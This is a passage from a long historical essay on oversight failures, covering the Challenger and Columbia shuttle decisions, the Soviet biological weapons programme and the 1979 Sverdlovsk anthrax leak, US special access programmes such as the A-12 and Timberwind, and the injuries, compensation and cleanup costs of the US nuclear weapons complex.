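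The argument in 1984 relied on Thiokol's calculation that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches and its finding that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed in the laboratory. The demonstrated safety margin was therefore 0.005 inches, less than 6 per cent. The true margin may have been wider, since one Thiokol manager later mentioned tests in which a ring sealed with 0.125 inches cut away. But the 0.090 figure came from a formula that engineers had fitted to scattered data. Feynman, who served on the commission, pointed out that some measurements were twice what the formula predicted.

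The ring that failed in April 1985, from the joint between a booster and its nozzle, had eroded by 0.171 inches. Managers explained that the formula did not apply because the ring had never sealed. The prediction therefore depended on a ring sealing, which was itself in doubt.

A safety test also made the damage more common. After assembly, technicians pumped air between the rings to check for leaks, and the air blew holes in the putty that later let hot gas through. When NASA tested the nozzle joints at 50 psi, 12 per cent of flights had damaged nozzle rings. The share rose to 56 per cent at 100 psi and 88 per cent at 200 psi. But tests at lower pressures could miss a leaking ring because the putty might hide the leak.

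### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected temperatures well below freezing on the morning of 28 January 1986, when Challenger was due to fly. In a teleconference with NASA the evening before, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight.

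Someone also objected that gas had got past a ring at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, answered that the damage at 53°F had been much worse, but he could not quantify his concern. This comparison left out the flights without damage. In the commission's table of earlier flights, heat or gas had reached a seal between booster segments on all four flights with joints below 65°F (18°C), but on only three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA had recovered. The higher test pressure does not explain the difference, because among the 15 flights on which technicians had checked these joints at 200 psi, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the 11 warm ones.

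Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch, and no engineer spoke for it. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers present agreed to launch. Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night he had felt he had to prove that the motor would fail, which he could not do.

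Mulloy considered the matter settled at his level and did not tell the managers who would give final approval for the launch. The joint that failed was at about 31°F (−1°C) at lift-off. Teitel writes that black smoke came from the lower part of the right booster and that a flame later spread towards the main fuel tank. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

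### One in 100 or one in 100,000

After the accident, Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle flight was to end in disaster. Working engineers estimated roughly 1 in 100, and managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. He observed that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Suppose each flight has the same chance *p* of ending in a loss, and one flight does not affect the next. The chance of no loss in 100 flights is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, so the chance of at least one loss is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

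- If *p* is 1 in 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.
- If *p* is 1 in 100,000, it is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.1 per cent.

Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. By the same method, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 22 per cent using the engineers' figure and 1 in 4,000 using the managers'. The accident made the managers' figure very hard to believe, although a single accident is not enough to establish an exact rate.

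The engineers also disagreed among themselves. For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, while Marshall's engineers estimated 1 in 300. The managers made a more basic mistake, arguing in one study that the chance of success had to be very close to 1 because the shuttle carried people. Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

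### Normalised deviance or a knowing gamble

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance, which also fits Windscale, in a book about Challenger published ten years after the accident, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes. She argued that managers and engineers at Marshall and Thiokol mostly followed NASA's rules. Each time they found unexpected damage, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and used that judgement as the starting point for the next flight. The division of work within NASA also hid the pattern. Senior officials received summaries and missed the problem without anyone having to classify it as secret.

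The rival explanation is that managers understood the danger and took the risk because they were under pressure to launch. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, says the commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Lund that a similar failure in a joint between segments could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Mulloy was responsible both for the launch constraint and for waiving it.

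For the years up to 1985, the evidence favours Vaughan. In August 1985 Thiokol told NASA's headquarters that the lack of a good second seal was "most critical", but concluded in the same briefing that it was safe to keep flying. People who believe they are concealing a deadly risk do not usually report it to their superiors. Boisjoly himself testified that test results had made him comfortable with flights in normal temperatures.

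A gamble better explains the decision on the night before Challenger's launch. Thiokol's managers had a clear recommendation from their own engineers not to launch, and reversed it without any new data that changed the risk. They may still have believed the launch was safe, because they had come to expect some O-ring damage after seeing it on earlier flights.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the people responsible were gambling, NASA could replace them, but if Vaughan was right, their replacements would probably make the same mistake with another part.

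### Columbia and independent technical authority

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint, changed many of its managers and flew 87 missions without losing a crew. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and made a hole in the heat-resistant edge of the left wing. Hot gas entered through the hole when the shuttle returned on 1 February.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had come to accept foam loss as it had earlier accepted damage to the O-rings. The design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the shuttle, but foam had come off on more than four-fifths of the flights for which the Board had usable pictures. Because the shuttles returned safely, managers gradually came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster, and NASA kept flying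 while it studied the problem.

During Columbia's flight, engineers tried to get military pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, as Boisjoly had been asked to do in 1986, and they could not do so without the pictures.

The Board wanted to stop programme managers from deciding how much of a safety margin they could give up. It recommended an independent technical authority, whose engineers would set the shuttle's technical requirements and alone could grant waivers from them. The authority would also decide which faults counted as anomalies and check that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this plan, Mulloy, who had been able to waive his own launch constraint, would have had to convince the authority's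 engineers first.

The authority would still depend partly on data from the shuttle programme, because the people who knew most about the shuttle worked there. It would also remain inside NASA, under the same head, so it could not replace oversight by Congress.

NASA adopted a version of the plan. In June 2006 its chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to approve a launch because foam might still come off the tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's head, overruled them and defended the decision in public. Unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch, he had heard the objections before he decided. The two officials who had objected did not press the matter, because a crew with a damaged shuttle could take shelter on the International Space Station. The shuttle flew safely that July.

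## Secret weapons programmes in the Soviet Union and the United States, 1973 to 1994

Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation, made medicines and vaccines openly and developed biological weapons in secret. Very few Soviet officials knew about the weapons. In the same years, the US Defense Department ran special access programmes and kept their details from most of Congress and many of its own staff. NASA had lost its safety margins while working largely in public, and the managers of these secret programmes had even fewer people who could notice a mistake.

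### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons worldwide in July 1969, and President Nixon announced the end of the American programme that November. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection. The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention took effect in March 1975.

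*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the secret order to create Biopreparat to 1971, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* dates its founding to 1973. Its civilian cover was partly genuine, since about half the staff worked on cures and antidotes. By Leitenberg's count, Biopreparat and three ministries eventually ran a combined 40 to 50 weapons facilities, as well as a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight of the facilities were plants held in reserve for a major war, and together they could have started making thousands of tons of germs and toxins within a year of an order.

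Some of the pressure for the programme came from scientists who wanted money for biology. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Soviet biologists had fallen far behind their Western colleagues. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, argued that genetic engineering could produce deadlier germs. He reportedly said that the Communist Party's Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas says the remark may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the programme's most influential promoter.

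The Soviet government classified its biological weapons work more highly than nuclear weapons because the work was about to become illegal. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how their superiors made decisions. The Politburo left most military questions to the Ministry of Defence, and a senior Soviet analyst later described "essentially no political oversight over the force-building process". He meant mainly nuclear forces, but nothing suggests that the Politburo watched biological weapons more closely.

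### The belief that the Americans were cheating

At compulsory briefings, KGB officers told scientists in the weapons laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some of the scientists found the briefings crude. According to Zilinskas, senior intelligence officers must have known that the American programme had closed, but they may not have told anyone else. Military intelligence also habitually exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for their projects. Sceptical officials outside the small cleared group had no evidence to support their doubts.

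The Americans had encouraged the suspicion themselves. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army gave the Soviets false information about chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the biological programme was continuing in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA did not find out until early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. A few officials had undermined the president's policy because nobody who knew it well was supervising them.

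The effect of the messages is uncertain. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote in their history that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both statements could be true, because Soviet leaders might have decided to cheat for other reasons and then made more anthrax than they otherwise would have. Leitenberg also notes that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, but this is weak evidence about a decision made 15 years earlier.

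Inspections might have exposed the false belief, but one visit did little. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were being converted into cancer research centres, and complained that the tour was superficial.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak and the story of tainted meat

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk that the Ministry of Defence ran separately from Biopreparat. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that the military did not notify the civilian authorities and that hospitals were told only to prepare for some kind of infectious disease.

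Doctors did not have laboratory confirmation of anthrax until 11 April. By then at least 14 people had died, according to the dates in a table of cases in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). Patients died on average three days after their first symptoms, so a late diagnosis left little time for treatment. But the fatal cases most commonly began nine or ten days after exposure, so a warning on 2 April could have given doctors about a week to find people who had been downwind and give them antibiotics.

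Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was believable because anthrax had occurred among livestock in the region since before 1917. Newspapers and posters warned residents about uninspected meat, and officials burned it at checkpoints. Medical teams disinfected patients' kitchens and gave antibiotics to their households, although many victims had breathed in the spores at work. From mid-April, doctors also vaccinated about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. The vaccinations may have saved lives, but nobody can calculate how many more an honest warning would have saved.

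The KGB confiscated the hospital records. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented the official account in the United States, attributing 79 of 96 cases to eating infected meat and the rest to skin infections. The American scientists who heard them, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

### Finding the source from homes, workplaces and wind

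Meselson and colleagues got permission to investigate in Sverdlovsk in 1992. They obtained the names of the dead from a government list used to compensate families, visited graves and asked relatives where each patient had been before falling ill. They identified both a home and a workplace for 66 patients, including some survivors, and mapped where these people had probably spent their days in the week of 2 April. Of the 66, 57 had probably been in a zone about four kilometres long that ran south from Compound 19, and three more lived in that zone.

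The release probably happened no earlier than 2 April. Five men who fell ill lived and worked outside the zone, but had attended army reserve classes at a base inside it, starting that day, and had gone home each evening. Weather records narrowed the range of dates. The wind blew along the line of the zone for most of 2 April, but in fewer than 2 per cent of the readings for the rest of the month. Livestock died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days after the release.

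A Russian official had objected that a leak at Compound 19 should have caused many more cases close to it. Meselson and colleagues answered with a standard model of how a cloud spreads. In the model, the concentration along the middle of the cloud falls by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 kilometres downwind. But the cloud also widens and reaches more people, so total exposure across its width falls by only a factor of four.

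The same model was used to estimate the size of the leak. About 2 per cent of the workers died in a building at a ceramics factory 2.8 kilometres downwind. An American estimate held that inhaling 8,000 spores would kill half the people exposed, and experiments on monkeys suggested how much individuals differ in their susceptibility. Together, these implied that a dose of nine spores would kill 2 per cent. For a worker in that building to inhale nine, Compound 19 would have had to release about 4 billion spores, which weigh a few milligrams. Other assumptions gave a figure 150 times larger, or nearly a gram.

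The method showed where and when the spores escaped, but not why. The usual explanation comes from Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, who told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. This fits the evidence, but so would any accident that put a small amount of dry anthrax into the air. Alibekov's account was probably second-hand, since the plant belonged to the military and Biopreparat's people generally learned about such work from military colleagues. An Infection Control Today article on later genetic research repeats the filter story, but it relies partly on Alibekov's account.

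Alibekov also said that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had been blowing towards the city. This seems much too high. At the ceramics factory 1 to 2 per cent of the workers fell ill, and even 2 per cent of Sverdlovsk's 1.2 million people would be 24,000.

Meselson and colleagues counted 66 deaths and 11 survivors. They started with 68 names on the compensation list, removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added an unidentified man. Soviet doctors had reported 64 deaths, and a summary of Guillemin (1999), in *Anthrax*, also uses that figure. The true number may be slightly higher than 66, because hospital lists included two deaths missing from the compensation list and the investigators could not rule out others at Compound 19, where they interviewed nobody.

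Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party's chief official in the region during the outbreak. In May 1992, as president of Russia, he reportedly said that the KGB had admitted a military cause. Soviet production of anthrax continued after the accident. The Ministry of Defence soon closed the plant and moved the work to Kazakhstan.

### Leaders who did not close the programme

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, knew that his country had an illegal biological weapons programme. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing proposals to destroy the stockpiles but keep the rest of the programme. According to Leitenberg, military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, so he may not have known its full extent.

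In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main laboratories, defected to Britain. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government about the programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, but Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. He was trying to hold the Soviet Union together and had come to depend on hardliners. He had formal authority over the programme, but could not rely on his officers to tell him the truth and was not prepared to admit it to foreign governments.

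Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and promised to close it and dismiss the officers in charge, but the officers kept their posts. In September of that year, Russia agreed to let foreigners into its military biological laboratories, but talks on how to arrange the visits broke down in 1996. The three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

### Special access programmes and the law on reporting them

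American secret programmes operated under much stronger legal limits. The Defense Department's rules allowed officials to set up a special access programme only if normal security procedures could not protect the information. In December 1987 Congress passed a law, now section 119 of title 10 of the US Code, on how the department had to report these programmes. *Special access programs* (U.S. Code, 1995) gives the text from that period.

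Each year the defence secretary had to give the armed services and appropriations committees a description of every special access programme in the budget, including its milestones, past spending and expected total cost. For each new programme he had to justify the secrecy and identify any existing programme with similar technology or a similar mission. A 1990 amendment barred the department from starting a programme until 30 days after it had notified the committees. This gave members time to object before the department had spent much money.

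The secretary could withhold particular information from these reports if he decided that including it would harm national security. He then had to give the information and his reasons to the chairman and senior minority member of each committee, and of the two appropriations subcommittees on defence. At most 12 of the 535 members of Congress would receive the withheld details. Programmes reported this way are known as "waived" programmes. The secretary still had to notify the committees before a waived programme began. Congress ended the annual reporting requirement from 31 December 2021, but kept the 30-day rule.

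### The A-12 and the missing bad news

The Navy's A-12 was a special access programme from the beginning. It was to be a carrier-based attack aircraft that used stealth technology to avoid enemy radar. In 1984 the deputy defence secretary ordered the Navy to have it in service by 1994. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won the development contract in January 1988. The companies would have to pay any costs above a ceiling of $4.777 billion, and the first flight was due in June 1990.

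In a draft budget paper of August 1989, the Pentagon comptroller's staff identified cost overruns and delays in the A-12 programme. That December Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, ordered a review of the A-12 and three other aircraft. The Navy's programme manager gave the reviewers strong assurances in January 1990, and they did not make proper use of the comptroller's figures. On 26 April Cheney told Congress that the A-12 would fly by early 1991 and stay within the price ceiling.

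On 31 May the Navy ordered the first six production aircraft for almost $1.2 billion. The next day the companies told the Navy that the flight would be late, that they could not absorb the overrun, and that the aircraft would miss some of its specifications.

Secrecy was one reason the warnings did not get through. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* says programme officials dropped the standard reporting procedures and excluded people who worked for Cheney and the Navy secretary. Cheney had every clearance he needed, but he could not inspect the programme without staff.

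The Navy's inquiry put more weight on the people running the programme. It found that the existing controls could have revealed the trouble if officials had used them properly. It also found that the companies should have reported the rising costs and that the programme manager had underestimated the significance of his own data. The Los Angeles Times (1990) quotes the inquiry's warning that such failures would happen again unless someone solved an "abiding cultural problem". The comptroller's staff had seen the problem despite the secrecy, which supports the inquiry's findings. But secrecy made the manager's assurances harder to challenge, because fewer outsiders could compare them with the figures.

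Members of Congress asked the inspector general to investigate the A-12, and in November 1990 his auditors told Pentagon leaders that the contractors' progress was poor enough to indicate default. In January 1991 Cheney refused to ask Congress for more money for the A-12, and the Navy cancelled the contract.

### Timberwind

In 1987, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization began developing Timberwind, a nuclear rocket for intercepting Soviet missiles. The organisation had budgeted about $139 million for it by 1991, and only about 100 people knew the programme existed. An outsider, Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, complained to the inspector general, who published findings in December 1992.

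*The TIMBER WIND Special Access Program* (1992), by the Department of Defense Inspector General, concludes that officials had not adequately justified the programme's special secrecy. One of their reasons was to hide the reactor's link to missile defence, which open studies had already discussed. They also wanted a lead over the Soviets and hoped to have the engine ready in three to five years, though experts thought it would take 17. Officials had not explained why the Restricted Data rules, which already protected nuclear information, were insufficient.

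Some officials had also worried that the Soviet Union would see the rocket as a violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The inspector general rejected this as a reason for secrecy, because presidential rules forbade classifying information to conceal violations of the law. He thought the secrecy had limited debate about the rocket's safety, its cost and whether it could work in time.

He found no dangerous conduct or evidence of illegal tests. The programme had adequate controls over its test plans, and its managers had compared other designs before choosing theirs. Defense Department officials rejected his findings on secrecy. They objected especially to a suggestion in the draft that the programme might have broken the Atomic Energy Act, and he revised it. The main loss was probably money. GAO told Congress in 1992 that the need for the rocket seemed to be fading because planners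 now favoured other kinds of interceptor.

### Why the F-117 did better

Defenders of special access programmes often cite the F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft. Lockheed won the development contract in November 1978 and first flew the aircraft in June 1981. The Air Force had it in service by October 1983 and did not admit it existed until 1988. Much of the praise comes from people who worked on the programme. The first production aircraft crashed on its maiden flight because of a wiring error, and two pilots died in crashes while the programme was still secret.

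The F-117 programme may have succeeded because it was small. The Air Force bought only 59 production aircraft, whereas the Navy still planned to buy 620 A-12s after Cheney's review. A small team can discuss a problem directly instead of passing reports through several offices. But Timberwind was also small, and its managers still set a schedule that experts considered impossible.

Oversight by people with security clearances is another possible explanation. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research until 1981, sponsored the F-117 and followed it closely. But the A-12 also had auditors and contract officers at the companies' plants, and the Navy inquiry recommended disciplining some of them for poor work. Their clearances gave them access to the figures, but they still had to recognise the problem and tell someone who could act on it.

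The F-117's sponsors also had better evidence than the A-12's. Lockheed had flown two small test aircraft before winning the contract, and it took engines and other parts from existing planes. No version of the A-12 had flown when the Navy agreed its price. The few officials cleared for the F-117 could check flight test results for themselves, while those reviewing the A-12 relied on its manager's assurances.

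## Injury, contamination and costs counted after the fact, 1986 to 2026

Pentagon leaders learned of the A-12's overrun within three years because the companies had to account for their spending. Most of the harm from making and testing American nuclear weapons was never recorded in any accounts, and its scale took about 40 years to come out. In February 1986 the Department of Energy, which had taken over the weapons plants, released about 19,000 pages of records on the Hanford plutonium plant. People living nearby learned that the plant had put large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air in the 1940s and 1950s.

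### How the damage stayed out of the budget

Residents who did not know about the iodine could not ask anyone to pay for the harm, and Congress could not fund a response to a hazard that officials had not disclosed. No outside regulator estimated the cost of the damage either, because the Atomic Energy Commission and its successors regulated their own weapons plants. GAO's March 2026 audit, *Nuclear Waste Cleanup*, notes that the Atomic Energy Act still generally authorises the Energy Department to regulate its defence nuclear facilities and their radioactive waste.

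Outside regulators eventually gained authority over the weapons plants because the plants' radioactive waste also contained dangerous chemicals. Under a 1976 law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states regulate hazardous waste, including the chemical part of radioactive waste. A federal judge ruled in 1984 that the law applied to a weapons plant at Oak Ridge. The Department of Energy set up a clean-up office in 1989. Once regulators could demand a clean-up, the department had to estimate what it would cost.

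The companies that ran the plants had little reason to worry about later costs. DuPont, which built Hanford, took a fee of one dollar, and the government agreed to bear its losses. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 let the Atomic Energy Commission protect its contractors in a similar way against claims from a nuclear accident. This indemnity had a sound purpose, since no insurer could have set a premium for a secret plant of a kind nobody had built before. But it also meant that the company that chose how to store waste did not pay if the waste leaked.

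Indemnity did not always prevent lawsuits. Environmental Law Reporter's *McKay v. United States* (1983) summarises a ruling that the government and two contractors could be liable for contaminated land near Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado. If the contractors had lost, taxpayers could have had to pay their bill under the indemnity.

GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (July 2026) found that the types of clean-up contract that put more risk on the contractor generally had the lowest cost growth. The department more often chose the types that put the risk on itself. The comparison may overstate the benefit of shifting risk to contractors, because companies are more willing to accept risk on work that is easy to define.

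Budgets also paid for plutonium rather than waste disposal, so Hanford's managers stored liquid waste in underground tanks and left its final treatment for later. About 55 million gallons remain in 177 tanks, according to GAO's *Hanford Cleanup*, published in May 2026. Some of the tanks have only one steel liner, and in January 2026 the department assumed that 12 of the 43 single-liner tanks in three groups were leaking.

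Production methods also made the waste harder to treat. Operators recovering uranium, caesium and strontium for reuse added solvents and other organic chemicals, which can stop grout, a concrete-like mixture, from setting around the waste. Because of this, 5 to 33 per cent of the less radioactive waste from the next 22 tanks will need extra treatment, according to industry estimates.

### Allen v. United States

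People who thought the weapons programme had injured them also faced sovereign immunity, the doctrine that nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Cass (1987), in *The Discretionary Function Exception to the Federal Tort Claims Act*, explains that Congress gave partial consent in that Act but kept immunity for "discretionary functions". These are decisions in which officials exercise judgement about policy, and the immunity applies even if they judge badly.

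In 1979 people who had lived downwind of the Nevada test site sued over fallout from the open-air tests. The suit had nearly 1,200 named plaintiffs, and the Tenth Circuit's opinion in *Allen v. United States* (1987) puts the deaths and injuries they alleged at about 500. Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 of the claims as a sample. In 1984 he decided 14 for the government and 9 against it, leaving one open. Monson (1985), in a paper also titled *Allen v. United States*, called Jenkins's 215-page opinion a landmark because it held the government liable for injuries and deaths from low-level radiation.

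The government appealed the claims it had lost, and in April 1987 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the discretionary function exception protected it, whether or not the tests had been safe or the warnings adequate. LSU Law's *Atomic Fallout Cases* records that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Uranium miners who said officials had failed to warn them of the dangers lost on the same ground.

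The exception has a reasonable purpose, because without it a judge hearing an injury claim could end up deciding whether the country should have tested bombs at all. But it can also have the perverse result that the government may be liable if an official forgets to warn a town, yet may not be if the official decides against a warning as a matter of policy.

Some claims got further. Another appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Norris, refused to dismiss a suit on this ground before trial. The suit concerned injuries to 220 workers at the Nevada site. The families in the Allen case, however, could now get money only from Congress.

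### Compensation in 1990, 2000 and 2025

Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990. It paid fixed sums to people who had been in specified areas during specified periods and later developed a listed disease, and they did not have to prove that radiation had caused it. Downwinders, who had lived in the path of the fallout, received $50,000, on-site test participants $75,000, and uranium miners $100,000.

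The original law covered people downwind of the Nevada tests but not those near the Trinity test in New Mexico. The programme stopped taking new claims in June 2024. Native News Online reports that by July 2024 the programme had paid more than $370 million to Native people, about 13 per cent of its total. That implies a total of roughly $2.8 billion over three decades.

For years the Energy Department helped its contractors fight claims from sick weapons-plant workers. In 2000 Congress created a separate compensation programme for these workers, including contractors' employees. Those with a qualifying cancer or with lung disease from beryllium, a metal used in weapons, could receive $150,000 and medical care. By the early 2020s the programme had paid more than $20 billion in compensation and medical bills, several times as much as the 1990 law had paid to miners, downwinders and test participants.

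A tax and spending law signed on 4 July 2025 revived the 1990 programme. It covered Trinity's victims for the first time, according to Axios' *Trinity Test-area residents to finally get reparations 80 years later* (2025). People with a qualifying disease who lived in New Mexico for at least a year between 1944 and 1962 can now claim, and the payment for downwinders and test participants rose to $100,000, according to Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *After Decades, Relief for Some Harmed by the Nuclear Weapons Industry* cites a congressional source's estimate that 125,000 previously excluded people will receive money. At $100,000 each, the payments would total $12.5 billion, more than four times what the programme had paid before.

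Claims close again on 31 December 2027. Stone (2025) criticises the deadline for leaving survivors and their families unsure whether Congress will renew the programme. The deadline also keeps the cost out of later budgets, although people will still develop cancers from old exposures after 2027.

### The human radiation experiments

Some of those injured were hospital patients. In November 1993 the reporter Eileen Welsome identified several people whom doctors had injected with plutonium, and in January 1994 President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE). With help from eight cabinet-level agencies, the committee searched government archives, including classified files, and had many of the papers declassified. It gathered hundreds of thousands of pages in 18 months and held public hearings.

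Between April 1945 and July 1947, according to the Nuclear Museum, doctors injected 18 people with plutonium, six with uranium, five with polonium and at least one with americium. The plutonium injections were meant to help protect workers. If doctors knew what share of the metal a person excretes, they could estimate from a worker's urine how much was still in the body. The patients could expect no medical benefit, and the committee found that, with one possible exception, nobody had told them so.

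The Atomic Energy Commission learned of the injections when it took over from the Manhattan Project in 1947, and it kept them secret. *The AEC's Reaction*, a chapter of ACHRE's report, concludes that the commission's reasons were "not directly related to national security". The best evidence is an April 1947 memorandum in which Colonel O. G. Haywood, a commission official, told staff to classify documents on human experiments as secret if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The secrecy worked as he intended, because most of the patients died without knowing they had grounds to sue.

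The committee on human radiation experiments reported in October 1995. It judged that the radiation had probably done less harm than the secrecy and the later failure to be honest with the public, according to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995). That comparison is hard to test because the lack of records and follow-up makes the physical harm hard to measure. The committee recommended an apology and compensation where officials had hidden the facts to avoid embarrassment or liability. It also wanted any future secret research on people to require informed consent without exceptions and review by a panel that included security-cleared experts from outside the government.

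Clinton apologised when he received the report, and in 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 people who had received injections. In 1997 Clinton ordered stricter consent and review rules for classified research. The committee had access that most earlier overseers lacked, but it could only make recommendations, and it began work about 50 years after the injections.

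### Adding up the weapons programme

Before 1998, people who wanted to know what nuclear weapons had cost usually looked at the Atomic Energy Commission's budget, according to Physics Today. Schwartz (1998) and his colleagues at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research centre, included much more in *Atomic Audit*. They counted the cost of building, deploying, controlling and dismantling the weapons, defending against an enemy's, keeping secrets, managing waste and compensating victims. The total for 1940 to 1996 was $5.48 trillion in 1996 dollars. *Nuclear Reckoning*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts this at about 29 per cent of all US military spending in the period.

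*Atomic Accountant* (Tyler, 1999) puts the cost of making warheads at $409 billion, about 7 per cent of the total, and the cost of the aircraft, missiles and submarines that carried them at $3.2 trillion.

NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear threats, calls the total a minimum because data for some programmes are missing, and some costs were hard to separate from other military spending. The Defense Department thought parts of the total too high and, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Study Challenges US Nuclear Costs* (1998), quickly disputed the study's figure of $35.1 billion for 1998 alone.

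### A liability that grows during the clean-up

GAO's March audit puts the Energy Department's environmental liability, the expected cost of its remaining clean-up, at $544.5 billion in the 2024 financial year, up from $520 billion two years earlier. The U.S. Treasury's *Note 14. Environmental and Disposal Liabilities* (2026) gives $538.6 billion for 30 September 2025. The whole government's environmental liability rose from $212 billion in 1997 to $666 billion in 2024. Consumer prices nearly doubled over those years, so the real increase was about 60 per cent.

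It rose even though the department's clean-up office has spent about $241 billion since 1989, as GAO reported in July 2026. Some of the growth comes from surveyors finding contamination that nobody had recorded, and some from delays and failed projects. GAO has long criticised the department's management of its contractors.

Even the current figure leaves out clean-up costs at sites where no feasible method exists yet, and some monitoring after 2100. GAO (2025) also relayed an auditor's finding that the clean-up office could not adequately support $39.1 billion of the 2024 balance. The Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) says the department's auditor again qualified its opinion, this time over parts of the estimates for four sites, including Hanford. In April 2026 the clean-up office estimated a different measure, the cost of completing its whole mission,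 at $641 billion to $840 billion.

### Hanford and the Manhattan Project in the same dollars

Hanford accounts for much of the uncertainty. The Energy Department's estimate for finishing the clean-up there jumped from $107 billion in 2016 to between $323 billion and $677 billion in January 2019 (EPA, 2025). The latest estimate, from April 2025, is $364 billion to $589 billion, with active clean-up lasting until 2086. Cary, in *Up to $590 billion still needed to clean up Hanford Site*, links the drop in the upper figure to an agreement with Washington State that lets the department set some of the waste in grout, which is cheaper than using glass.

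Consumer prices rose roughly eighteenfold between 1945 and 2025, so the Manhattan Project's $1.9 billion is about $34 billion in 2025 dollars. The remaining cleanup at Hanford alone would cost between 11 and 17 times as much. The comparison is partly unfair, because Hanford made plutonium for four decades after the war, and an estimate that runs to 2086 depends on assumptions about future prices. But the government has already spent $65 billion cleaning up the site, according to Exchange Monitor, nearly twice the cost of the project that built it.

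Suppose an official in 1945 had foreseen the lower estimate of $364 billion, which is about $20 billion in 1945 prices. Economists would discount that sum by working out how much money, invested in 1945, would grow to cover it by the time it was due. If *C* is the future cost, *r* the annual return above inflation and *t* the number of years, the present value is *C*/(1 + *r*)*ᵗ*. For simplicity, the table assumes that the whole bill falls due in 2045.

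| Return above inflation | Value in 1945 of $20 billion due in 2045 |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | $7.4 billion |
| 3 per cent | $1.0 billion |
| 5 per cent | $150 million |

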